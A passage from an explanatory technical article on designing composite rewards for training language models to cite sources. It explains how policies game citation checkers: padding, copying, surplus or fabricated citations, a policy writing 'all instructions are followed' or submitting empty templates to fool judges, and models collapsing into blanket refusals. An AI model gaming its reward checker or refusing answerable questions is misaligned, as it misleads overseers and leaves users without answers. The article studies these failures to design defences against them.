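# Composite rewards for training language models to cite sources without gaming the citation score

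## What a citation reward measures and how it can be gamed

Grounded generation means producing answers whose claims should be supported by documents, either supplied by the user or retrieved by search. Bing Chat and Perplexity made the format familiar, with a few paragraphs of prose and references after the sentences. These references help a reader verify each claim only if the cited documents support it. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark for this kind of writing. On its open-ended how and why questions, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fully supported by the passages they cited.

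A claim in an answer is attributed when the answer cites a source that supports it. Developers can train for attribution directly, with a reward that rises as cited sources support more of the claims. Because this reward measures only the citations, a model can raise its score while its answers stay the same or get worse. This is called attribution gaming. A common defence is a composite reward, which adds terms for other qualities, such as correctness and coverage of the question. Which terms to add depends on what the citation score doesn't measure.

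### From answer to reward

The model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and some documents and writes an answer with citations. A checker (a second model or a program) splits the answer into claims and tests each claim against its cited source. The results add up to a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

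The test is often natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. For example, the premise might be "The Harwick light opened in 1871", about an invented lighthouse. The hypothesis that the lighthouse dates from the nineteenth century is "entailed", because anyone who accepts the premise must accept it too. The hypothesis that the tower stands 34 metres tall is "neutral", and the hypothesis that the lighthouse opened in 1902 is "contradicted". Gao and colleagues use an NLI model called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters, and score a claim 1 if the source entails it and 0 otherwise. A reward built on this score treats a claim the same way whether its source contradicts it or never mentions it.

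A common choice of learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question, scores them all, and works out how far each reward $r_i$ lies above or below the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model of 4 billion parameters to find the paper cited in a given passage. The model makes eight attempts per passage, and each attempt receives a pass-or-fail reward. A clip limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model.

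Now suppose that three thorough answers score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and a one-sentence answer scores 1.00. The mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the advantages are −0.88, −0.56, −0.24 and +1.69. Training makes all three thorough answers less likely and the short one more likely. A trick must appear by chance in at least one sampled answer before training can reinforce it, but the policy writes a great many answers during a run, which gives a trick many chances to appear.

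### Recall and precision on a small example

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their claim. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim. A claim scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. A citation scores 1 for precision if its claim scores 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the claim but the other cited passages together do.

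Suppose a user asks for the history of the Harwick lighthouse, and the policy returns four claims with five citations.

| Claim | Cited passages | What the passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871. | A | A gives the opening year | 1 | A: 1 |
| It is a granite tower 34 metres tall. | B, C | B gives material and height; C describes the keeper's cottage | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
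| Its lamp went electric in 1926. | D | D gives the date | 1 | D: 1 |
| A storm tore off its gallery in 1953. | E | E reports a storm in 1953 that broke the harbour wall | 0 | E: 0 |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Here, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

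These formulas don't take into account the question, the right answer or length. Deleting the last three claims raises both measures to 1.00. Evaluations therefore usually add another measure. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), an early attempt to train for citations with rewards, also measures how many key points of a reference answer the response captures.

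### Ways to raise the score without a better answer

The lighthouse answer can gain points in at least six ways that do nothing for the person who asked.

- The policy says only one safe thing. "The lighthouse opened in 1871", with passage A behind it, scores 1.00 on both measures.
- It refuses. "The documents do not allow a reliable answer" contains no claim that needs a citation, so there is nothing to average, and a designer who sets the empty case to 1 pays full marks for silence. A lower value can do the same damage on hard questions, because GRPO only asks whether the refusal beat the other attempts.
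- It adds true but irrelevant facts. If passage A also names the architect, the mayor, the contractor and the first keeper, four more sentences with correct citations lift recall to 7/8 and precision to 7/9, and the false claim about the gallery is still there.
- It copies. The answer reproduces passage B word for word and cites it. Gao and colleagues tried this with the top search result, once in full and once with only its first two sentences, and both versions earned almost perfect citation scores. Only the separate measures caught them, fluency for the full passage and correctness for the two sentences. The developers of DR Tulu, an open research model, met copying of retrieved text in training.
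- It attaches surplus citations. Two more passages that also give the year 1871 raise precision from 3/5 to 5/7 with no change to the text. ALCE tolerates redundant sources on purpose, since human writers often cite several for an important claim. Under a reward for recall alone, the policy could put every passage behind every sentence at no cost.
- It writes what the checker wrongly accepts. If the checker tends to pass any claim that shares a date and a topic with its source, the sentence about the gallery passes, because passage E does mention a storm in 1953.

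### A bad target or a mistaken checker

A careful person who applied the same definitions by hand would give the first five of these answers the same high marks. The fault there is in the designer's choice of target, which leaves out what the user wanted, and not in the checker. In the last case, the careful person would reject the claim about the gallery, so the checker is at fault. Even a flawless checker would reward one-sentence answers, so fixing a bad target requires other terms or conditions in the reward. Checker errors require a better or repaired checker, because a coverage term would not stop it from accepting unsupported claims.

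Some reported checker errors are crude. During early runs of *AdvancedIF* (2025), which rewards a model for following instructions, the policy began to write statements such as "all instructions are followed" in its responses, and the checker gave credit for it. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), the policy had to propose research ideas, and a judge model compared each proposal with the abstract of the real paper. The policy learned to submit an empty template with phrases such as "your answer here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract in its prompt and gave full reward. Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), rose sharply, and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The developers discovered the problem by reading samples with full reward. Neither project trained on citations, but a citation checker also reads the source beside the claim,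 so it could plausibly fill in a vague claim in the same way.

Checkers also wrongly penalize honest answers. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example of a sentence with two citations, one supporting the whole sentence and the other only half. ALCE's precision rule counts the second citation as irrelevant, though a reader would find it reasonable. Long cited passages can also exceed the NLI model's input limit when joined together. Errors like these train the policy to drop good citations, although it can't exploit them.

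Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults, checker error and faults in the target, separately. Their reward came from rubrics (lists of weighted criteria written for each question) rather than citations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, and one checker decided which criteria each answer met. To find checker error, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models and counted the criteria that the checker had credited but all three models rejected. To find faults in the target, they compared the assessments of strong judges that had the rubric with those of strong judges that did not.

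Both faults showed up. A weak training checker produced about seven times as many wrong credits as a strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the checker accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things. In 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it matched the topic but missed the precise claim. All three errors have counterparts in citation checking. A sentence with two facts and a source for only one is an example of the first, and the lighthouse gallery is an example of the third. Even with the strong checker, the target was still flawed. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The panel is also made up of language models, so its verdicts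 are a better reference but can still be wrong.

### Accurate checkers that failed in training

High accuracy on a labelled dataset, even 95% or 99%, is not enough to show that a checker is safe to use as a reward. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of why. It examines rewards learned from human annotations and three ways they can go wrong: annotators mislabel a whole group of examples, the data contain an accidental correlation, or the data lack examples of some kind of text.

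For the mislabelling case, they used Sudoku, where anyone can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a classifier on a million completed grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled valid, all ending in the digit 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on test data from the same source, but it also accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. When they used it as the reward for a model that completes grids, about 85% of the model's outputs soon ended in 7. The reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

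The accidental correlation came from real translation data, in which experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. After training, more than three quarters of sampled translations contained an ellipsis, and translation quality never matched that of the model before training.

Their experiment with summaries is the closest to a citation reward. The policy had to summarise several articles, and a classifier with 79% accuracy rewarded it for being faithful to each of them. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words). After training, over 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that the articles technically entail such summaries. By the test above, much of the fault lay in the target, because the reward did not require a summary to be informative.

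A reward's accuracy on a fixed dataset is an average over the texts collected for it, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. The policy can therefore learn to produce the kind of text that the reward wrongly scores highly, even if such errors are rare in the dataset and barely lower the average. All of these runs used a KL penalty, which did not prevent this. In a further translation run, even a large penalty did not remove the repetition that had developed. The models were small and predate current language models, and Pang and colleagues set out to show that gaming happens, not to measure how often.

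### Fabricated citations after post-training

It is harder to determine whether rewards of this sort have already shaped released models. Naboulsi (2026) tried to find out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using publicly preregistered hypotheses and analyses. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy measure while doing worse on what it stands for. The models cited from memory, without retrieved documents, so the failure studied was citing works that do not exist.

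The study tested twelve checkpoints from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The checkpoints ran from the base model (trained only to continue text) through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the final release. Each answered 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Each question came in four versions: on its own, with a request for at least two citations, with permission to admit uncertainty, and with a request for a long answer that did not mention sources. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fake.

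Asking for citations had the clearest effect. In post-trained models, it raised the share of answers containing fabrications from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they almost stopped citing. Length does not explain the rise in post-trained models, since asking for a long answer produced a rate about 28 points lower than asking for citations. When Naboulsi added three checkpoints, the rise in post-trained models held. However, one of the new checkpoints, a base model, also fabricated more when asked for sources, so the fall among base models is not a general rule.

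The more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because training rewards it, post-training should raise fabrication most on obscure questions, where a real source exists but is hard to recall. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size with twelve checkpoints, but the effect was still absent with fifteen, when the chance was 83%. Most of the rise had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which does not fit well with the reward being the cause, because that stage trains models to imitate example answers and uses no reward.

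Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations and their format, without checking that the cited works exist. On answers from a model family it had not seen, it preferred the final release to the base model in 85.8% of pairs. It was rewarding the number of citations, since the figure dropped to 51.6%, close to a coin toss, among pairs with equal numbers of citations.

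Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot look up will invent some, even if no reward encouraged it to. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether the reward or instruction-following is responsible. The absolute rates are also uncertain. A language model with web search did much of the checking, and about a fifth of its "fabricated" verdicts were wrong in a hand-checked sample. Its standards also shifted partway through, and one person supplied all the human labels. The differences between conditions are more reliable.

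In grounded generation, where the policy cites from a fixed set of retrieved documents, a few lines of code can catch an invented source. A citation to a real document that does not support the claim is much harder to catch, and Naboulsi's judge recorded no cases of that kind. The finding about quantity still applies, since a reward for the presence of citations favours whichever policy cites more if nothing checks their content.

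## Rewarding citations together with correct answers and justified refusals

A developer who writes a citation reward must decide which claims need a source, how much credit to give a half-supported claim, and how much to penalize an invented or useless citation. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe their decisions in enough detail to check. Their model, DR Tulu, has 8 billion parameters and searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long report. One term of its reward is for citations, but the main term comes from rubrics, which Shao and colleagues keep revising during training.

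### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

A program splits the report into claims and lists the IDs of the passages each claim cites. A checker (GPT-4.1-mini) then reads those passages joined together and gives the claim two marks.

The recall mark, $r$, is 1 if the passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they don't support it. If a claim has no citation, the checker decides whether it needs one. If it does, $r$ is 0, and otherwise $r$ is 1. A reward that scored only cited claims would let the policy avoid low marks by leaving citations off doubtful claims.

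The precision mark, $p$, is 1 if the joined passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. Uncited claims automatically get 1. The two marks combine into an F1 score for each claim, and the reward averages these scores over all claims:

$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}, \qquad R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{f} + 0.4\,v$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average F1, and $v$ is the share of cited IDs that match a passage the search returned. If the report cites nothing, $v$ is 0.

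The four claims about the Harwick lighthouse would score as follows.

| Claim | Cited passages | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871. | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is a granite tower 34 metres tall. | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its lamp went electric in 1926. | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A storm tore off its gallery in 1953. | E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The average F1 is 0.92 and all five IDs are real, so the reward is 0.95. The same answer had a citation F1 of 0.67 under the ALCE definitions. Citing passage C, about the keeper's cottage, no longer lowers the score, because the checker judges B and C together and B is relevant. The claim about the gallery gets two thirds of full credit because passage E does report a storm in 1953. A stricter checker would give that claim 0, but the reward would still be 0.85, since 40% of it depends only on citing real passages.

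Several of the tricks from the lighthouse example still work under this formula. The single sentence "The lighthouse opened in 1871" scores 1.00. Surplus citations don't lower the score as long as the joined text stays relevant, and they can partly offset an invented one. If one ID in five is false, $v$ is 0.8, and adding five real IDs raises it to 0.9. Remarks that need no source also help. If the checker rejects the gallery claim outright, adding four sentences such as "Lighthouses warn ships of rocks" raises the average F1 from 0.75 to 0.875. A refusal scores 0.60 if the program counts it as a claim that needs no citation.

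Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting one training run in two at step 650. They kept the reward in one branch, removed it from the other, and trained both to step 1,300. The branch without it scored slightly higher on average over four benchmarks, 61.2 against 60.6. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics produce most of the improvement. However, both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison only shows that the model didn't need the reward for the next 650.

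The main run lasted much longer. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the checker slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare their own research model with DR Tulu and report DR Tulu's scores at two steps in between. All the scores below come from SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. The overall score is the mean of the other four columns.

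| DR Tulu checkpoint | Citation reward | Rubric coverage | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | not yet used | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| Step 1,000 | off since 650 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900 | still off | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Final model | on again from 3,350 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

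Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, both citation scores fell by about two points while rubric coverage rose by almost five, so the overall score barely moved. After the reward returned, precision recovered but recall did not. These are small differences from a single run, and repeated evaluations of research models vary. Still, they suggest that developers should track the citation scores separately, because an overall average can hide a decline. The large early gains are more reliable, and they don't depend only on the training checker's judgments, because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the scoring.

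### Limiting surplus citations

One of DR Tulu's published answers appears to contain padding. Asked how a particular gene variant causes disease, the model listed experiments that could settle the matter. Such proposals need no source, but after suggesting tests in cultured cells, the model added that variant catalogues emphasise the need for such studies, and cited a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". A list of variants is unlikely to contain that advice. Similar remarks with citations follow the other proposals. The model may have learned this habit from the example answers it imitated before reinforcement learning, not from the reward.

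The simplest defence is to count. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained six small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about tables. The models write their reasoning in steps and cite the table cells behind each step. The reward adds up the correctness of the answer, the share of cited cells that exist (with weight 0.3), the support that an NLI model finds for each step in its cited cells (0.5) and a term for parsimony (0.2). A step that cites $n$ cells gets a parsimony score of

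$$\text{parsimony}(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le 3 \\ (8-n)/5 & 3 < n < 8 \\ 0 & n \ge 8 \end{cases}$$

and the term is the average over all steps. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy then retrained two of the models with one term missing.

| Model | Reward | Parsimony | Support for steps | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | all terms | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 7B | no parsimony term | 0.604 | 0.952 | 0.612 |
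| Qwen 7B | no support term | 1.000 | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 8B | all terms | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Llama 8B | no parsimony term | 0.575 | 0.899 | 0.626 |
| Llama 8B | no support term | 0.996 | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Without the parsimony term, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two, and the cited cells supported the steps slightly less well. This is direct evidence that a simple limit on the number of citations can stop over-citation, at least for table cells.

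The limit also doesn't distinguish useful sources from useless ones, so it would not catch passage C in the lighthouse example. The first three citations in a step carry no penalty, and the policy can spread surplus ones over more steps. Three passages per claim would be a generous allowance, since a passage can hold a hundred words, while a cell holds a word or a number. Training also shortened the answers from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, and some models came to write only a single step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy leave open whether this is good concision or over-compression. The formula does not penalise extra steps, but the reward averages over steps, so writing one well-supported step is safest.

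A more discriminating defence uses a checker to judge which citations are useful. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use one in AWA-RL, a method that trains a model to answer questions requiring several searches of Wikipedia, such as finding a person's birthplace and then a fact about that place. Each training question comes with a list of the facts needed to reach the answer. The checker counts how many of these facts appear in the cited passages, which gives a coverage score. It also grades how many citations are redundant or irrelevant on a four-point scale, with penalties of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In the lighthouse example, two of the five citations (C and E) are redundant or irrelevant. This share, 40%, counts as a moderate problem and carries a penalty of 0.5.

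In the final score, coverage has weight 3, answer correctness (or the refusal reward) has weight 2, and the redundancy penalty has weight 1. Zhang and colleagues rescale each term separately before adding them, so the exact penalty for a surplus citation depends on how much the attempts at a question differ. With these weights, citing several passages may still raise a policy's score when it is uncertain which one matters. The experiments vary the refusal reward and the training data but never remove the redundancy penalty, so its effect is untested. The penalty also requires a list of necessary facts for each question, which multi-step question datasets provide but ordinary user questions do not.

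In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu and colleagues base 50% of the reward on rubrics, 20% on format, 20% on the quality of the citations for each claim and 10% on using the search tools. During reinforcement learning, citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and recall from 61.4 to 72.2. But the ablations changed only how the rubrics were built, not the reward weights, so this study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citation term.

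For a long report, the best available design is probably to judge each citation and also limit the number of citations, as a backstop that takes little compute. RSAT supports only the limit, and only on tables.

### Making citations count only for correct answers

The RSAT ablation also shows why the reward needs separate terms for correct answers and supported claims. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed the support term, the models answered about as well as before, and slightly better in one case. They still cited cells that existed, but those cells had almost nothing to do with the steps. Rewarding correctness, valid references and brevity did not teach the models to cite the right evidence. However, the same NLI model supplied the reward and measured the result, and no person checked its outputs.

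The opposite failure is an answer with perfect citations that misses the question. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, guard against it by making the citation reward depend on correctness. Their method, Ground-GRPO, trains models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer from a fixed set of documents. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a reference answer word for word. It then gains another 0.5 if the cited documents support it, for a total of 1, or loses 0.5 if they do not, for a total of 0. A statement without a reference answer earns 0 whatever it cites.

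Suppose the question is when the Harwick lighthouse opened, and the reference answer is 1871. The first sentence of the lighthouse answer earns 1. The sentences about the tower and the lamp earn nothing, so the policy can't earn points for true but irrelevant facts, but the false sentence about the gallery carries no penalty. The policy could also write three separate sentences proposing 1869, 1870 and 1871 and earn full marks for the last one. Putting all three years in one sentence would fail because no source would support it. Matching the exact words also suits names and dates better than explanations.

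Open-ended reports rarely have one reference answer. To work around this, Zhu and colleagues break a topic into smaller and smaller questions, find documents that answer each one, and write both the research question and its rubric from this material. Many of the rubric's criteria therefore state a specific fact that the report should contain.

To test whether such criteria detect errors, Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports from their trained model and made a corrupted copy of each, changing three to five facts such as names, dates and negations. The checker scored the original above the copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% when it used rubrics written from the question and a set of search results. The result is encouraging, but each copy contained several errors, and a single error in a sentence that no criterion covers could still go undetected. Questions had only seven criteria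 on average, and about 40% of these concerned reasoning or synthesis rather than particular facts.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

If only answers earn points, training never rewards the policy for saying that the documents are insufficient. Sim and colleagues therefore add a refusal reward in a second stage of training, in which half of the questions have no answer in the documents. On these questions, the policy earns up to 1 for refusing and nothing for answering, apart from points for format. On answerable questions, it earns 0.5 just for attempting an answer, plus the usual points for correctness and citations.

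A program compares each response with a standard sentence of apology and counts the response as a refusal if the similarity is above 0.85. A user might prefer a refusal that explains what is missing and what the documents do establish, but such a refusal could fall below the threshold and count as an answer. The reward therefore probably favours the standard apology.

Sim and colleagues measure success with a score that averages answer correctness, citation quality and the ability to refuse at the right time. Models that reason before answering gained an average of 11.5 points, and models that answer directly gained 7.0. Despite these average gains, Qwen3-4B got worse on one dataset when it answered directly, with correctness falling from 62.5 to 51.3. The Llama model without reasoning answered 1–4% of questions before training and all of them afterward, so the refusal reward did not teach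 it when to refuse.

The ablation compares the first stage alone, the second stage alone, and the first followed by the second. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, using both stages improved the ability to refuse correctly, and in most it gave the highest overall score. The first stage has neither a refusal reward nor unanswerable questions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the questions. It also does not show what the exact-match reward or the citation reward contributes alone.

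Zhang and colleagues studied the reward for refusing more closely, using a model with 7 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal earned a fixed amount in between. When the model was not fine-tuned on example searches before this training, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions.

The GRPO formula may explain why such a small reward has such a large effect. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a question, of which 15 are wrong and earn 0, and one is a refusal that earns 0.05. The mean reward is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.012, so the refusal has an advantage of +3.87. A correct answer worth 1 would have the same advantage in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. As refusals become more common, fewer attempts can succeed, so more groups contain no correct answer, which encourages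 further refusals. Zhang and colleagues also point out that refusing is much easier than searching in several steps.

Their solution, AWA-RL, sets the price separately for each question. They first measure how often an earlier version of the model, trained without a refusal reward, answers question $i$ correctly. This success rate is $p_i$, with a minimum of 0.05. The base reward for refusing is

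$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - p_i^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that Zhang and colleagues call the courage factor. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. Answering earns $p_i$ on average, so it pays better than refusing once the success rate exceeds about 25%. With $\gamma = 1$, this point rises to 50%. Zhang and colleagues place it differently, because they compare the refusal reward with $p_i^{\gamma}$ and not with $p_i$, but the policy earns points only for real successes.

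A correction then adjusts the price during training. Let $\mu$ be the refusal rate that the success rates imply for a batch of questions, and let $\hat{\mu}$ be the actual rate. Written out, the final refusal reward is

$$r_{\text{ref}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{base}} - \dfrac{\hat{\mu}-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(1+R_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } \hat{\mu} \ge \mu \\[2ex] R_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{\mu-\hat{\mu}}{\mu}\,(1-R_{\text{base}}) & \text{if } \hat{\mu} < \mu \end{cases}$$

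Suppose the expected refusal rate is 20% and a hard question has a base reward of 0.45. If the model refuses 40% of the batch, the reward for refusing drops to 0.09. At 60% it is −0.28, and if the model refuses everything it is −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a wrong answer. This drop prevents the collapse, whereas a fixed reward would stay the same however often the model refused. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward for refusing rises towards 1. Zhang and colleagues smooth the measured refusal rate over several steps so that random variation between batches does not disturb the reward.

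The table shows outcomes per 1,000 questions, averaged over three benchmarks. The number of wrong answers is 1,000 minus the other two counts.

| Starting point | Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior fine-tuning | none | 493 | 17 | 490 |
| No prior fine-tuning | fixed, 0.05 | 0 | 999 | 1 |
| No prior fine-tuning | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 459 | 246 | 295 |
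| After fine-tuning | none | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| After fine-tuning | fixed, 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning | fixed, 0.4 | 469 | 338 | 193 |
| After fine-tuning | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 529 | 192 | 279 |
| After fine-tuning | adaptive, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 484 | 306 | 210 |

With prior fine-tuning and $\gamma = 0.2$, the model gave 23 fewer correct answers and about 157 fewer wrong ones. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, rose from 0.559 to 0.662. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, fell from 0.552 to 0.529. The adaptive reward produced 41 more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of wrong ones.

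The adaptive reward's advantage shrinks when the model refuses more often. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it gave 15 more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.4, but also 17 more wrong ones. A developer who fine-tunes first and wants a cautious model may therefore do nearly as well with a fixed reward. The adaptive reward matters far more for a model without prior fine-tuning, because every positive fixed reward that Zhang and colleagues report led to at least 92% refusals and no correct answers. The comparisons vary $\gamma$ but keep both parts of the adaptive reward, so they don't show whether the per-question reward or the correction accounts for most of the benefit.

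Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data without rewarding refusals had even less predictable results. When such questions made up 30% of the data, the model without prior fine-tuning refused 52% of test questions, while the fine-tuned model refused fewer than 2%.

AWA-RL can reward a refusal that the documents do not justify, because the refusal reward depends on how often the model succeeded before and how often it refuses now, not on what the search returned. A model that finds the answer to a difficult question and then refuses gets the same refusal reward as one that finds nothing, although it may lose points for citation coverage. Ground-GRPO bases its reward on whether the documents contain the answer, which is closer to what a user of grounded generation wants, but someone has to label every training question. Zhang and colleagues warn that models have less knowledge of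 underrepresented groups and minority cultures. A larger reward for refusing where the model is weak could therefore train it to refuse questions about these groups and cultures more often.

### What correct and well-cited answers can still hide

A model can answer from memory and then look for a passage that supports the answer. The resulting text may be identical to text the model derived from the passage, so a reward that compares only text and sources gives both the same score. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy cite Wallat and colleagues (2024), who argue that for this reason citations should be correct and should also reflect the reasoning that produced the answer.

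Zhang and colleagues give an example in which their trained model guessed an answer before looking for a source. The question asked what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people, who lived where the racing team founder Erich Zakowski was born. The first search gave his birthplace, East Prussia. Before searching for the Curonians, the model wrote in its reasoning that they had assimilated or disappeared and that it needed a source for this. The next search returned a passage saying that the Curonians merged with other Baltic tribes, and the model planned to give that answer and cite the passage. The citation would have supported the claim, but the claim doesn't match the reference answer. A third search found a passage about Curonians whom the Soviet Union expelled from East Prussia after the Second World War, and the model changed its answer. If its first guess had been right, the model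 could have stopped at the first passage that agreed, and the final answer would not have shown that it had guessed before finding evidence.

As a separate method, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had models answer the question first and then add citations in a second pass by matching their reasoning to table cells. On average, only 12.7% of the outputs had the required format. Most of the others were empty or ordinary prose, so the experiment shows that small models struggle with this task, but it doesn't show whether citations from a second pass are less honest. A more direct test would remove or alter the cited passage and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the source. None of the rewards described above includes such a test.

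How much this matters depends on the use. A reader who only wants to verify a claim can do so regardless of the order in which the model found its evidence. The danger is greater when sources disagree, because a model that looks for agreement tends to cite the passages that support its answer. The reader then sees several good citations and no sign of the dispute.

The Curonian search includes a small example of this too. According to another passage in the results, people often confuse the Kursenieki, who lived in East Prussia until modern times, with the extinct Curonian tribe, because several languages use the same name for both. The final answer treats them as one people without mentioning the confusion. It matches the reference answer and its citations support it, so it would earn full marks for correctness.

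A source can also be wrong. If passage A misprints the year in which the Harwick lighthouse opened, a careful checker will approve the false date, because it tests only whether the passage supports the claim. A correctness term helps only if the reference answer comes from a different source. If it comes from the same documents, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*, the error can enter the rubric, and the policy then loses points for giving the right date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation in the searched documents can shape what a model learns to treat as true, and that a checker may penalise valid minority views.

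Shao and colleagues evaluated source quality with 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, built from answers that medical experts had agreed on. Besides answer correctness and citation support, they measured whether the report cited the type of evidence the question asked for, such as tests in patients' cells, and whether it said how its sources relate, for example by confirming or contradicting each other. A developer could turn both of these last measures into reward terms. The second would be easy to game in its present form, because one sentence connecting two sources is enough to pass. The measure of citation support also has a gap, because when only a source's title is available, the checker is instructed to accept the citation if the title suggests that the source is relevant.

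## Adding detail, relevance and coverage of the question

A reward for support alone favours short answers because each added claim is another chance of error. Suppose the policy gets 95% of its claims right and its errors are independent. An answer with one claim then has a 95% chance of containing no error, compared with 60% for ten claims and 36% for twenty. A reward that averages over claims penalises length less, but a policy that states its surest claims first still lowers its expected average with each claim it adds. The surest claims may also be irrelevant to the question.

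Developers have tried three remedies. The first rewards detail, the amount of supported information in an answer. The second rewards relevance, which a judge model tests by deciding whether the answer is better than an earlier one. The third rewards coverage, the share of the points required by the question that the answer addresses. Much of the evidence on how these rewards behave in training comes from models that answer from memory and cite nothing, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a model that cites documents.

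### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined factual accuracy, detail and relevance in one reward, but left out coverage. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason at length and then answer from memory. A tool called VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims from each answer, searches the web for evidence on each claim and checks whether the evidence supports it. The answers contain no citations, so the reward doesn't measure citation quality.

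An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Any other answer earns

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \text{win}$$

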